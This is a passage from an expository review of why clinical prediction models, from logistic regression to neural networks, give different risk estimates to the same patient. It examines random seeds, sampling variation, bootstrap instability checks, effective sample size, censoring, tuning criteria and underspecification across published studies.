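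Some newer networks trained on health records also add chance after training. Like text generators, they continue a patient's record with plausible future events, and the predicted risk is the share of generated futures in which the outcome occurs. If that share would be 10% over unlimited futures, an estimate from 100 futures has a standard error of 3 percentage points, even with one fixed network. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) considers an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000 and a patient at ten times that risk. More than 90% of the time, 100 futures will include no cases, and the patient's score will be no higher than average. The paper proposes estimators that need fewer samples for the same precision. Repeating the prediction with the same network isolates this noise, whereas changing the training seed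 would mix it with differences between networks.

The Stanford study's most striking number, a tau of 0.59 for diabetes, is weak evidence about near-equal models. The logistic regression had three times the network's AUPR (0.018 against 0.006), while the network had the higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.83). A developer would therefore have had grounds for choosing between them, so the contrast in their stability is not a contrast between equivalent models. It is also unclear how similar the ten diabetes networks were in performance. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues report that every standard deviation of AUPR was below 0.01, which is a small spread for a score of 0.4 but could exceed a score of 0.006.

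The diabetes networks had only 701 positive examples to learn from, the fewest of the four outcomes. This scarcity may have made their predictions more sensitive to chance, but the count alone does not explain the pattern, since the COPD networks had about half as many as the heart failure networks and were more stable. Dusenberry and colleagues found related evidence in the mortality data. They trained a version of their network that learns a range of plausible values for each word's weights in the clinical notes, and its predictions for individual patients had a spread similar to that of the 200 replicas. The ranges were narrowest for common words such as "the" and "and", and widest for words that appeared only a few hundred times in more than 40,000 records. The seed determines which value in the spread a patient receives, but the width of the spread may depend on how many similar patients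 the model has learned from.

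## The view that disagreement comes from too little data

Many medical statisticians trace the disagreement to the sample of patients used to develop each model. If the same method were applied to another sample of the same size from the same population, it would produce a different model. The statistician Frank Harrell therefore calls any fitted model an "example model", a phrase Riley and Collins (2023) adopt in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. On this view, a patient's predicted risk is one of many that different samples could have produced. The spread of those risks, called sampling variation, is wider when the data set is smaller. The argument applies even to a logistic regression whose result does not depend on a random seed.

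### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins simulated a population in which half of people have the outcome and one predictor determines each person's true risk. They drew a sample and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the predictors' weights and sets some to zero. The regression could use the real predictor and ten irrelevant ones. They then predicted risks for 100,000 other people, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each of several sample sizes. With only 100 people per sample, the models varied at four levels:

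- Level 1 is the mean predicted risk in the population. The true value was 0.50, and 95% of the models had a mean between about 0.42 and 0.58.
- Level 2 is the whole distribution of predicted risks. Its shape changed from model to model, and so did the calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against predicted risks.
- Level 3 is the mean predicted risk in a subgroup. Among people with low values of the real predictor, it mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3.
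- Level 4 is the predicted risk of an individual. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predictions from 0.14 to 0.85.

A modest sample can stabilise the mean predicted risk (level 1) because errors for different people partly cancel. Estimating an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05 takes 385 people, because 1.96 × √(0.25/385) = 0.05. At that size the calibration curves were also fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, a person with a true risk of 0.5 could receive a prediction about 0.1 away from it. Standard minimum sample sizes mainly secure stability at the first two levels, but a clinician advising one patient needs stable individual predictions (level 4).

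### The bootstrap check

A developer has one sample and doesn't know anyone's true risk. The *bootstrap* gets round this by treating the development data set as if it were the population and drawing new samples from it. Riley and Collins recommend seven steps:

1. Use the finished model to predict a risk for every patient in the development data set.
2. Draw patients at random from that data set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
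3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating the whole process that produced the original model, including the selection of predictors and the tuning of settings.
4. Use the new model to predict a risk for every patient in the original data set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction alongside all the bootstrap predictions.
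7. Summarise and plot the spread.

Step 3 is the easiest to shorten and the most important to do in full. If a developer selects eight predictors from thirty and then refits only the final equation, the check does not measure the instability of the selection. Any splitting of the data also needs to be repeated. When Riley and Collins held back 300 of 752 patients to recalibrate a random forest, the average instability of its predictions rose from 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

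The main display is the *prediction instability plot*. Each patient's original prediction is on the horizontal axis, with that patient's bootstrap predictions in a column above it. For a stable model the points lie close to the diagonal, and for an unstable one they spread far above and below it. A numerical summary for patient i is

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) × Σ |p̂ᵦᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

where p̂ᵢ is the original prediction, p̂ᵦᵢ is the prediction from bootstrap model b, and the sum runs over all B bootstrap models. MAPE stands for mean absolute prediction error, although here it measures distance from the original model, not from the truth. For models with a decision threshold, the *classification instability index* gives the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of it.

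Resampling a small or unrepresentative data set can understate the true instability, because the data set is a poor substitute for the population. For neural networks, the spread across refits also includes variation from the random seed unless the developer fixes it, so a wide spread doesn't by itself show that data are scarce.

### The same model from 500 patients and from 40,830

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) applied the check to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments whose patient data are public. They use the term "multiverse" for the collection of models that other samples would have produced. Their model was a lasso logistic regression that predicted death within 30 days from eight variables, including age and blood pressure. They built it first from all 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and then from a random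 500, of whom 35 died.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MAPE, average over patients | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
| MAPE, least stable patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Range of bootstrap predictions at an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

A developer who looked only at the AUROC, or C statistic, would have slightly preferred the model from 500 patients. The developer would not have seen the problem in the bootstrap models' C statistics either, since 95% of them lay between 0.77 and 0.82. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, the statistic averages over 16,275 pairs, so large changes in a few patients' predicted risks hardly affect it. The narrow range probably also makes the models look better than they are, because they were tested on the same 500 patients from whom every bootstrap sample was drawn.

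The range of 0% to 80% shows only the extremes across 500 models, so the average MAPE of 2.3 percentage points is more representative of a typical patient. That is still substantial when the average risk of death is 7%.

### How instability becomes miscalibration

Unstable predictions tend to be too extreme when a developer applies the model to new patients. Suppose that each predicted risk equals the correct risk plus an error caused by chance patterns in the sample. The patients with the highest predictions will include many whose errors are positive, so fewer of them will have the outcome than the model predicts. Errors are mostly negative among the lowest predictions, so more of those patients will have the outcome than predicted. Statisticians measure this with the *calibration slope*, which relates outcomes in new patients to the log-odds of their predicted risks. The ideal slope is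 1, and a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme.

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated models that predict complications of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. For ordinary logistic regression, the calibration slope (ideally 1) averaged 0.45 when models were developed on data from 75 women and 0.89 with 456. With a slope of 0.45 and no other miscalibration, only 73% of women with a predicted risk of 90% would have complications.

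Penalties such as the lasso are meant to correct this, and on average they do. With 75 women, the lasso's mean slope was 0.95. But the middle 95% of individual models had slopes from 0 to 3.18, so the one model a developer builds could be badly miscalibrated in either direction. With 456 women, the range was 0.76 to 1.33. A developer can check for this problem with a *calibration instability plot*, which overlays the calibration curves of all the bootstrap models, each computed on the original data. If the curves are widely scattered, the chosen model may be miscalibrated in new patients, even if its own curve looks good.

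However, a stable model can still be inaccurate. With 456 women, a random forest of shallow trees had slightly narrower 95% intervals for individual risks than the lasso, with a mean width of 21 points against 24. But its predictions were on average 9.0 points from the true risks, compared with 5.1 for the lasso, and its mean slope was 1.63. The forest pulled everyone's predicted risk too far towards the middle. A model that gave every patient the overall event rate would be even more stable, but it couldn't distinguish between patients.

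### Whether to report the uncertainty of one patient's risk

If a predicted risk is one draw from many, a single number doesn't show how much those draws vary. In the BMJ article *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that models should also supply an interval or a distribution. One tool, CRASH, already does so for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is high, so the interval supports the prediction. The heart attack model built from 500 patients gives one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which includes both fairly low and very high risks.

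Accounting for uncertainty can change the point estimate. The BMJ article describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the bootstrap distribution is skewed and its mean is 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy if he used the mean. The difference between the two estimates is small, and it changes the decision only when a patient's risk is close to the threshold.

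Opponents of reporting intervals argue that a risk already expresses uncertainty. A patient told that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years still does not know whether they will be one of them, and a second layer of uncertainty may confuse more than it helps, cause anxiety or reduce trust. Decision theory also offers them some support, because when the choice is between treating now and not treating, expected utility depends on the mean risk, not on the width of the interval around it. Riley and colleagues accept much of this. They do not recommend giving every patient an interval by default, and they value the interval mainly as a guide to how strong the evidence is and whether to seek more before acting. That seems right, and it makes the interval more useful to regulators, guideline writers and clinicians than to most patients. However, members of the patient groups they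 consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions.

Riley and Collins call these intervals "stability intervals" and avoid the term "confidence interval" because no fitted model is true and an individual's true risk is hard to define. The intervals are not guaranteed to contain a patient's true risk.

### Effective sample size

A standard deviation of three percentage points means little to most patients. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed translating it into a number of similar patients. Imagine observing the outcomes of N people with exactly this patient's predictor values and using the proportion who had the outcome as the prediction. If the true risk is p, that proportion has variance p(1 − p)/N. The *effective sample size* is the N that makes this variance equal to the sampling variance of the model's prediction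 p̂:

N = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂).

In practice, the predicted risk stands in for p. A predicted risk of 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points gives 0.09/0.0009 = 100, so the prediction is as certain as one based on observing 100 identical patients.

A patient's effective sample size can be far smaller than the data set. In a subset of 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, only 28 arrived in shock, meaning that their circulation was failing. Their effective sample sizes were 25 to 28 in a linear regression on age and shock, and 22 to 56 in a logistic regression. Leaving shock out of the model would raise these numbers and make the patients' predictions more certain, but the predictions would be less accurate because shock strongly predicts death.

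The original formulas covered only regression models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine learning by estimating the variance of each prediction with a bootstrap. They used a parametric bootstrap, which keeps the same patients but draws new outcomes for them from the fitted model's predicted risks. They chose it because it was more accurate in simulations than resampling patients. They then built five kinds of model from 23,034 American GUSTO-I patients, using the same 15 candidate predictors. All five had C statistics of 0.82 or 0.83 when tested on 17,796 patients from other countries.

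| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 | 0.6 points |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 | 0.7 points |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 | 1.6 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 | 2.2 points |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 | 15 points |

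The last column gives the formula's result for a patient with a predicted risk of 10% and the model's median effective sample size. Although the neural network and the logistic regression have almost identical overall scores, the neural network's predictions for such a patient would vary nearly four times as much across samples as the logistic regression's.

The comparison favours regression because an effective sample size takes the model's assumptions as correct. Logistic regression assumes that each predictor acts in a specified way across all patients, so it can learn about a 40-year-old partly from people of 70. If that assumption is wrong, the prediction is precise but biased, and the effective sample size doesn't reflect the bias. The effective sample size can also exceed the size of the whole data set when a patient's predicted risk is very close to zero, as the 63,125 does. The random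 forest's median of 4 probably reflects its untuned default settings more than forests in general. In 752 GUSTO-I patients, Riley and Collins cut a forest's average MAPE from 4.7 to 1.9 points just by limiting the depth of its trees.

### Disagreement in data sets of millions

Disagreement persists in very large data sets, where it should disappear if scarce data were the cause. In a study of 3.6 million patients, models of cardiovascular risk gave the same individuals different predictions, and replicas trained on Stanford's records of 1.58 million patients ranked people differently.

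Defenders of the scarce-data view can reply that the total number of patients is the wrong count. A patient with a rare profile has few similar patients even among millions. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics already allow more than a million combinations, so a data set of 3.6 million has fewer than four people per combination on average, and many combinations have none. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for logistic regression:

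Var(log-odds of p̂) = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n.

Here n is the number of patients in the development data, x is the row of the new patient's predictor values, and I is the average information that one patient contributes about the model's weights. Doubling n halves the variance for everyone, but the factor x I⁻¹ xᵀ depends on the patient and stays large for people with unusual predictor values. If a patient's factor is 100 times the typical one, the same precision requires 100 times as much development data.

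Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, tested how sample size affects individual predictions. They treated British primary care records of nearly two million women as a population, drew 1,000 samples of each size, built a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk from each sample, and predicted risks for a separate group of women. For women at 9–10% risk according to a model built from the whole population, the table gives the median width of the range containing the middle 90% of each woman's predictions.

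| Women in each sample | Median C statistic | Range of predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.857 | 14.4 points |
| 2,954 | 0.863 | 9.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.867 | 5.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.868 | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 1.6 points |

As the number of women increased from 10,000 to 100,000, the C statistic rose by only 0.001, while the range shrank by more than two thirds. Choosing models by their overall scores didn't remove the instability either. At 10,000 women, keeping only the third of models with the highest C statistics reduced the range from 5.2 to 4.3 points, and keeping the third with the most accurate average risk reduced it to 4.8.

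Small samples are a concern for models in use. The American guideline equations for cardiovascular risk in African-American men came from 1,647 people, close to the smallest sample that Pate and colleagues tested. But the same results are evidence that too little data does not explain disagreement between models built on millions of patients. The range of predictions for a patient shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 3.6 million people would bring it down to about 0.3 percentage points for a typical woman at 9–10% risk. Their model had only nine predictors, and a regression that small can give most people a stable prediction without millions of patients. Of the 23,034 American heart attack patients, five had an effective sample size below 30 under a regression with seven predictors, and sixteen did under one with fifteen.

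Too little data can therefore explain disagreements about unusual patients, but not large disagreements between simple models about ordinary ones. The explanation is stronger for flexible models. With these models, data can be scarce for nearly every patient, as the neural network's median of 193 from 23,034 patients shows. Developers with more data also often add inputs and parameters, which offsets part of the benefit.

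Sampling variation also includes only the differences that arise when the same method is applied to a different sample. Riley and Collins deliberately leave out differences between competing methods. Thomassen and colleagues note that their bootstrap doesn't capture a developer's choice of which models to consider. Their five models gave many of the same patients substantially different risks despite using the same data and predictors. More patients would make each model's risk estimates more repeatable, but would bring different models' estimates together only if the methods converge on the same risk.

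## The view that models differ systematically

Some disagreements would remain however many patients or seeds a developer used, because the models have different inputs, treat incomplete records differently or have learned different rules. A *systematic difference* between two kinds of model is the disagreement that remains after averaging each one's predictions over many seeds. In an early example, Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2005) applied five logistic regressions that predict early death to the 40,830 heart attack patients in GUSTO-I (*Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction*). Three of the regressions came from earlier studies and two from the GUSTO-I data. These regressions had no random step in training, so the seed cannot explain why the five disagreed.

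The team sorted the predicted risks into categories and compared the models in pairs using weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Weighted kappa measures agreement between two models, counting disagreements between distant categories more heavily than those between neighbouring ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For most pairs of models it was below 0.6, which means their weighted disagreement was more than 40% of what chance alone would produce.

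Part of this was miscalibration. The three older models predicted too many deaths on average, which the team could correct by changing each equation's intercept. Changing the intercept shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how each model ranks patients. The older models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78, which rose only to 0.78 or 0.79 when the team re-estimated their weights for GUSTO-I. The two GUSTO-I models were more detailed and reached about 0.82, perhaps partly because the team tested them on the same patients used to build them. "Equally valid" therefore describes the three older models better than it describes all five.

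Steyerberg and colleagues see the choice of predictors as a main concern, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that half of patients are old and, independently, half have low blood pressure. The risk of death is 2% for young patients with normal pressure, 10% for patients with only one of these risk factors, and 30% for those with both. A model that uses only age predicts a risk of 6% for young patients and 20% for old patients. A model that uses only blood pressure predicts 6% for normal pressure and 20% for low pressure. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have identical overall scores, but for an old patient with normal pressure the first predicts 20% and the second 6%, and fitting them to more data would not remove this difference.

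### Nineteen methods for cardiovascular risk

Models with the same inputs can also differ systematically. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 ways of predicting ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 English general practices. One was QRISK3, an established British equation, and all but one of the others used its 22 predictors. The 12 machine learning families included logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks from several software packages. Li and colleagues treated each package's version as a separate family because the choice of software can lead to different settings.

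All the models had C statistics of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03. Yet patients with a risk of 9.5–10.5% under QRISK3 had much lower risks under several of the others:

| Model | Range of predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (caret package) | 2.2–5.8% |
| Neural network (caret) | 2.4–7.2% |
| Random forest (caret) | 2.9–9.2% |
| Random forest (scikit-learn) | 3.1–9.3% |

Each of these ranges pools many patients who share a QRISK3 risk but differ in other ways, and the team fitted each machine learning family on 100 samples, so the width of a range does not show how much one patient's prediction varies. The position of the ranges is more informative, because all four lie entirely below 9.5%. For a neural network, the middle 95% of differences across the whole test set ran from 23.2 percentage points below QRISK3 to 0.1 above it. Chance in training would push some predictions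 up and others down, so such a one-sided gap needs another explanation.

The logistic regression had the lowest range in the table, so the gap is not simply between traditional statistics and machine learning. The four models all ignore *censoring*, which occurs when a patient's follow-up ends before the outcome is known.

### How ignoring censoring lowers predicted risk

Some patients leave a practice, die of something else or reach the end of data collection before ten years have passed. A yes-or-no classifier needs a label for each of them, and modellers commonly label everyone without a recorded event as free of disease. Suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 10% chance of disease in the first five years and, if they remain well, another 10% in the next five. In the first five years, 100 fall ill. Half of the other 900 then move away, and 45 of the 450 who stay fall ill later. The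 database contains 145 cases, so the classifier learns a risk of 14.5%.

The true ten-year risk is 19%. A *survival model* arrives at this figure by counting patients only while they are under observation. It estimates a 90% chance of staying well in each period, so the chance of staying well for all ten years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. QRISK3 is a survival model, as are several of the other statistical models that Li and colleagues tested. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* notes that machine learning researchers often use yes-or-no classifiers instead. Survival versions of random forests existed when Li and colleagues did their study, but the available software could not handle data sets as large as theirs.

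Censoring could account for the whole shift at the 10% level. If risk is constant over time, a patient with a ten-year risk of 10% has a 4.8% risk over the first 4.7 years, and 4.8% is the middle of the neural network's range. Most patients had incomplete follow-up. When Li and colleagues removed those who were lost before year ten without developing the disease, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million remained.

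In this case the records can show which group of models is wrong. Calibration plots that accounted for censoring showed that models ignoring it underpredicted disease. The Brier score barely reflected the problem, because it is low for almost any model when an outcome is rare.

Removing censored patients creates a different error. In the example, dropping the 450 who moved away leaves 145 cases among 550 patients, or 26%. *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* compared four approaches and found that removing these patients can bias a model. It recommends keeping them and then recalibrating the model, because keeping them tends to make models underestimate risk.

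Recalibrating the average may not be enough, because censoring affects some patients more than others. Younger patients left the English practices more often, so a classifier would miss a larger share of their future disease. Flexible models may also learn the length of follow-up. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) points out that a model may be able to infer a record's date from its contents, and that the date determines how much follow-up was possible before data collection ended. Such a model could give patients with recent records low risks only because they have had little time to fall ill. A simpler model might miss the pattern, and the two would then disagree about recent patients in particular.

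Censoring does not explain all the disagreement in the study. Li and colleagues found that removing censored patients changed the size of the predicted risks but not how much they varied between models. The same algorithm gave different individual risks in different software packages, and adding predictors did not make the models agree more closely. At a treatment threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% of the 223,815 patients above it under QRISK3 would fall below it under another model. But 13.6% of the 691,664 patients at or below it would rise above it, which a purely downward bias could not cause. Earlier work on QRISK3 had traced uncertainty about individuals' risks to unmeasured differences between practices and to modelling choices, such as whether to include changes in disease rates over time.

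Li and colleagues conclude that survival models that clinicians can explain, such as QRISK3, are preferable for long-term risks. Their results support preferring survival models, but the study did not test whether explainable models are more accurate for individuals. The logistic regression, one of the easiest models to explain, was badly miscalibrated.

### Two patients with a suspected clot

Censoring is not an issue when doctors can establish a diagnosis immediately. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, of whom 1,146 had deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, a blood test called D-dimer, previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.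 A logistic regression of this size needs only 266 patients by a standard calculation, so any large errors in the regression are unlikely to be due to too little data.

The team used a decision threshold of 2% because a missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill. The table shows two of the patients, and its last two columns come from the study's classification results. Like the lasso, ridge regression is a penalised logistic regression. A support vector machine fits the boundary that best separates patients with and without a clot.

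| Model | AUROC | Patient 195 | Patient 1142 | Patients flagged at 2% | Clots among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% | 36% | 74% | 2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 2.8% | 3–37% | 100% | – |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% | 37% | 36% | 5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% | 3–37% | 100% | – |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% | 3% | 31% | 6% |

Three models place patient 195 below the threshold, and two place the patient above it. For patient 1142, the highest risk estimate is about twelve times the lowest, but all five models flag the patient, so this larger disagreement matters less for care.

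Much of the spread comes from how each method produces a probability. Each of the random forest's 1,000 trees predicted either a clot or no clot, and the forest's predicted risk was the share of trees that predicted a clot. If a third of similar patients have a clot, most trees will predict no clot, because most of the patients they base the prediction on do not have one. For instance, if each tree used the majority outcome among 25 patients drawn from a group with a 36% risk, only about 7% of trees would predict a clot. This probably explains why the forest gave patient 1142 a risk of 3%. The support vector machine does not produce probabilities, so the software fitted a second regression to convert its output into probabilities. Yusufujiang and colleagues found clear miscalibration in both models.

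Ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average risk, here 19%. It gave all 6,087 patients a risk of at least 2%, so it flagged every one of them. The study also found that it slightly underestimated high risks, as expected from this shrinkage. Recalibration could therefore remove at least part of the gap between ridge and ordinary regression for patient 195.

That leaves logistic regression and the neural network, which Yusufujiang and colleagues judged to be well calibrated. The two models agree to within 0.1 percentage points on patient 195 and 1 point on patient 1142. The researchers still conclude that modelling choices cause disagreement beyond what miscalibration explains, because the two models classified patients differently at the threshold. But about 5% of the patients to whom the network gave a risk below 2% had a clot, and in a calibrated model that figure would be under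 2%. Either the network was miscalibrated at low risks or its classification results contain an error. Either way, the study gives little evidence of large disagreements between models that are calibrated at the decision threshold.

### Five models of death from COVID-19

Machine learning methods that perform equally well can also produce predictions with differently shaped distributions. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five such methods to predict death in 4,377 Brazilian patients with COVID-19, using 22 measurements taken around admission. Three were boosted tree methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), one was a random forest, and one was TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance for small tables of data. All had AUROCs of 0.85 or 0.86.

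The team compared pairs of models using R², the share of the variation in one model's predicted risks that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. R² ranged from 0.56, for the random forest and LightGBM, to 0.80, for XGBoost and CatBoost. R² does not measure disagreement directly. If one model's predicted risks were always double another's, their R² would be 1, while two models that ranked patients identically could have a much lower R² if one gave more extreme probabilities. This may partly explain the lowest value, since LightGBM's predictions clustered near 0 and 1 and the random forest's were more often intermediate.

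The five models all classified the same 66.5% of test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly, and they disagreed about the other 22%. If each model had misclassified 20% of patients independently of the others, all five would have been right about 33% and all wrong about 0.03%. The models therefore shared many of their mistakes. The patients whom every model misclassified also differed from the rest in age, breathing rate and several blood results. Models can thus have systematic errors in common, and comparing their predictions will not reveal those errors.

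The study altered its training data, which makes it hard to separate the remaining disagreement from miscalibration. About 28% of patients died, and the team duplicated their records until deaths and survivals were equally common. This multiplies the odds of death in the data by about 2.5, so a model that learned the altered risks perfectly would predict 22% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that such corrections made logistic regressions strongly overestimate risk without improving their AUROC. Flexible methods may respond to the duplicates differently, which could add to the disagreement. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho do not report calibration.

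The duplicates also weaken the study's evidence that models differ by type of patient. In a group with low white blood cell counts, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.75, while the other methods reached about 0.85. But the five patient groups add up to 4,384 people, more than the whole cohort, and half of them died. These totals match the training set after duplication. When the team tested each method by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, copies of the same patient could appear in both parts. A method that memorises patients would score higher as a result, so TabPFN's lower score may not be a real weakness.

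### The criterion for choosing settings

Before training a model, a developer chooses settings such as the depth of its trees, usually by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best score. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of score matters. They used Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer, and colorectal cancer in patients with anaemia. For each of these three tasks, they tuned four tree-based algorithms with 15 scores, including AUROC, log-loss, accuracy and recall, which produced 180 models.

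Models with similar AUROCs often predicted very different risks for the same patient. Among the gradient boosting models for colorectal cancer, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5%, the average for the whole group, to 51%. The choice of criterion could cause such differences systematically, because the criteria measure different things. Log-loss penalises every departure from the correct probability, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a patient falls, so it treats predicted risks of 3% and 50% the same if both lie above the threshold.

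Not all 180 models were near-equal, however. Among those built with AdaBoost, another tree-based method, the models tuned on three of the criteria had the best AUROCs but the worst calibration. The others were well calibrated but discriminated at least 10% less well, so a developer would have had reasons to choose between the AdaBoost models. Vereijken and colleagues found that log-loss or the Brier score gave a good balance for most of the algorithms, and they advise against tuning on recall, precision or accuracy alone.

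They also report that most pairs of models agreed on the classification of more than 70% of patients, and they illustrate the remaining disagreement with a figure of about 13,002 of the 43,342 patients in the lung cancer test set. That figure is 30% of the test set, so it is an upper limit on disagreement for those pairs, not a count of patients whose classifications differed.

Chance probably contributed to these differences too. Tuning on AUROC often failed to produce the model with the highest AUROC. This can happen when several combinations of settings perform almost equally well and small random variations in the cross-validation determine which one is selected.

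### Underspecification: how a seed can select a rule

The comparisons above attribute systematic differences to developers' choices, but networks can learn different rules even when every deliberate choice is the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading clue improves accuracy on the data. One skin cancer network, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on those images would tend to use the marks, so retraining would reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, the data do not determine whether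 a model uses the clue, so it can depend on the random seed.

Their clinical example is a recurrent network that estimates, every six hours, a hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained it with five random seeds for each of three designs (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), which differ in how the network carries information forward in time. The 15 networks scored similarly, from 34.6 to 36.6, on a version of AUPR adjusted for how common the outcome is.

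The networks could use hospital routine as a shortcut. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood, which staff usually measure overnight or in the morning as part of a large routine panel. Staff often take later samples because someone is already worried about the patient. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, at 2.2% to 2.4%, but it accompanied 6.2% of the creatinine samples taken between midnight and 6 am and 9.2% of those taken after 6 pm. A network can therefore predict kidney injury partly from the time of the sample and which tests the doctor ordered, and these patterns may change when a hospital changes its routine.

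D'Amour and colleagues altered the test records to find out how much each network relied on such clues. They moved each patient's record to another time of day, then also removed blood tests outside a basic panel of seven. Two LSTM networks that differed only in their seed scored 35.4 and 35.5 on the original midnight-to-6 am records, but the two alterations together lowered the first network's score by 1.2 points and the second's by 1.8.

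The alterations also changed the two networks' decisions about different patients. When the team moved records with an overnight creatinine sample to the evening and removed the extra tests, one network dropped 1,700 warnings of kidney injury and the other dropped 1,663, with only 646 in common. The changes affected a small share of the roughly 333,000 overnight samples, but the two networks had clearly learned to give different weight to the time of day and the extra tests.

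The records were artificial, and the clues are not purely administrative, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain real information about a patient's health. The experiment therefore shows that the networks use the clues differently, but it does not establish whether a network should use them more or less.

The team trained an LSTM without the time of day as an input, and its score of 36.8 was as good as any of the others. But its internal state still contained enough information to identify the time of day with 85% accuracy, presumably drawn from other patterns in the record. This suggests that developers can change which inputs a model uses without losing accuracy, though removing one column may not be enough to remove the information it contains.

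Simple models can be underspecified as well. D'Amour and colleagues used linear regressions to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. The variants fell into 129 clusters, and those within each cluster were so closely correlated that one could stand in for another. The team built 1,000 models, each with a different choice of one variant per cluster, and trained them on data from 82,309 British people. A model's performance in other British people barely predicted its performance in people of other ancestries (a correlation of 0.13). These models disagree because of an arbitrary choice of inputs, not a random seed in training.

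Checking models against clinical knowledge can also reveal such differences. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model for violations of monotonicity, where the predicted risk falls as an input rises although clinicians expect it to increase, or the reverse. Two models with the same AUROC may differ in how often they violate these expectations.

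Underspecification can produce disagreements that fit both the chance view and the systematic view. A seed may by chance lead one network to rely on the timing of blood tests, but the network then applies that rule to every patient with unusually timed tests. Averaging over seeds would remove the difference between replicas, so it counts as seed noise. A hospital that installs a single network, however, would still see a consistent error in a recognisable group of patients.

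### Which comparisons can rule out chance

Researchers need to know how much each method's predictions for the same patients change when they retrain it before they can attribute a disagreement to the method. Most of these studies cannot provide that figure.

| Study | Fits of each method | What else may cause the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Steyerberg and colleagues | One, with no random step | Different development patients |
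| Li and colleagues | 100 per machine learning family | Sample, settings and seed vary together |
| Yusufujiang and colleagues | One | Seed, for the forest and the network |
| Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho | One, on a single data split | Seed and choice of training patients |
| Vereijken and colleagues | One per algorithm, task and criterion | Seed and cross-validation split |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Five seeds per design | – |

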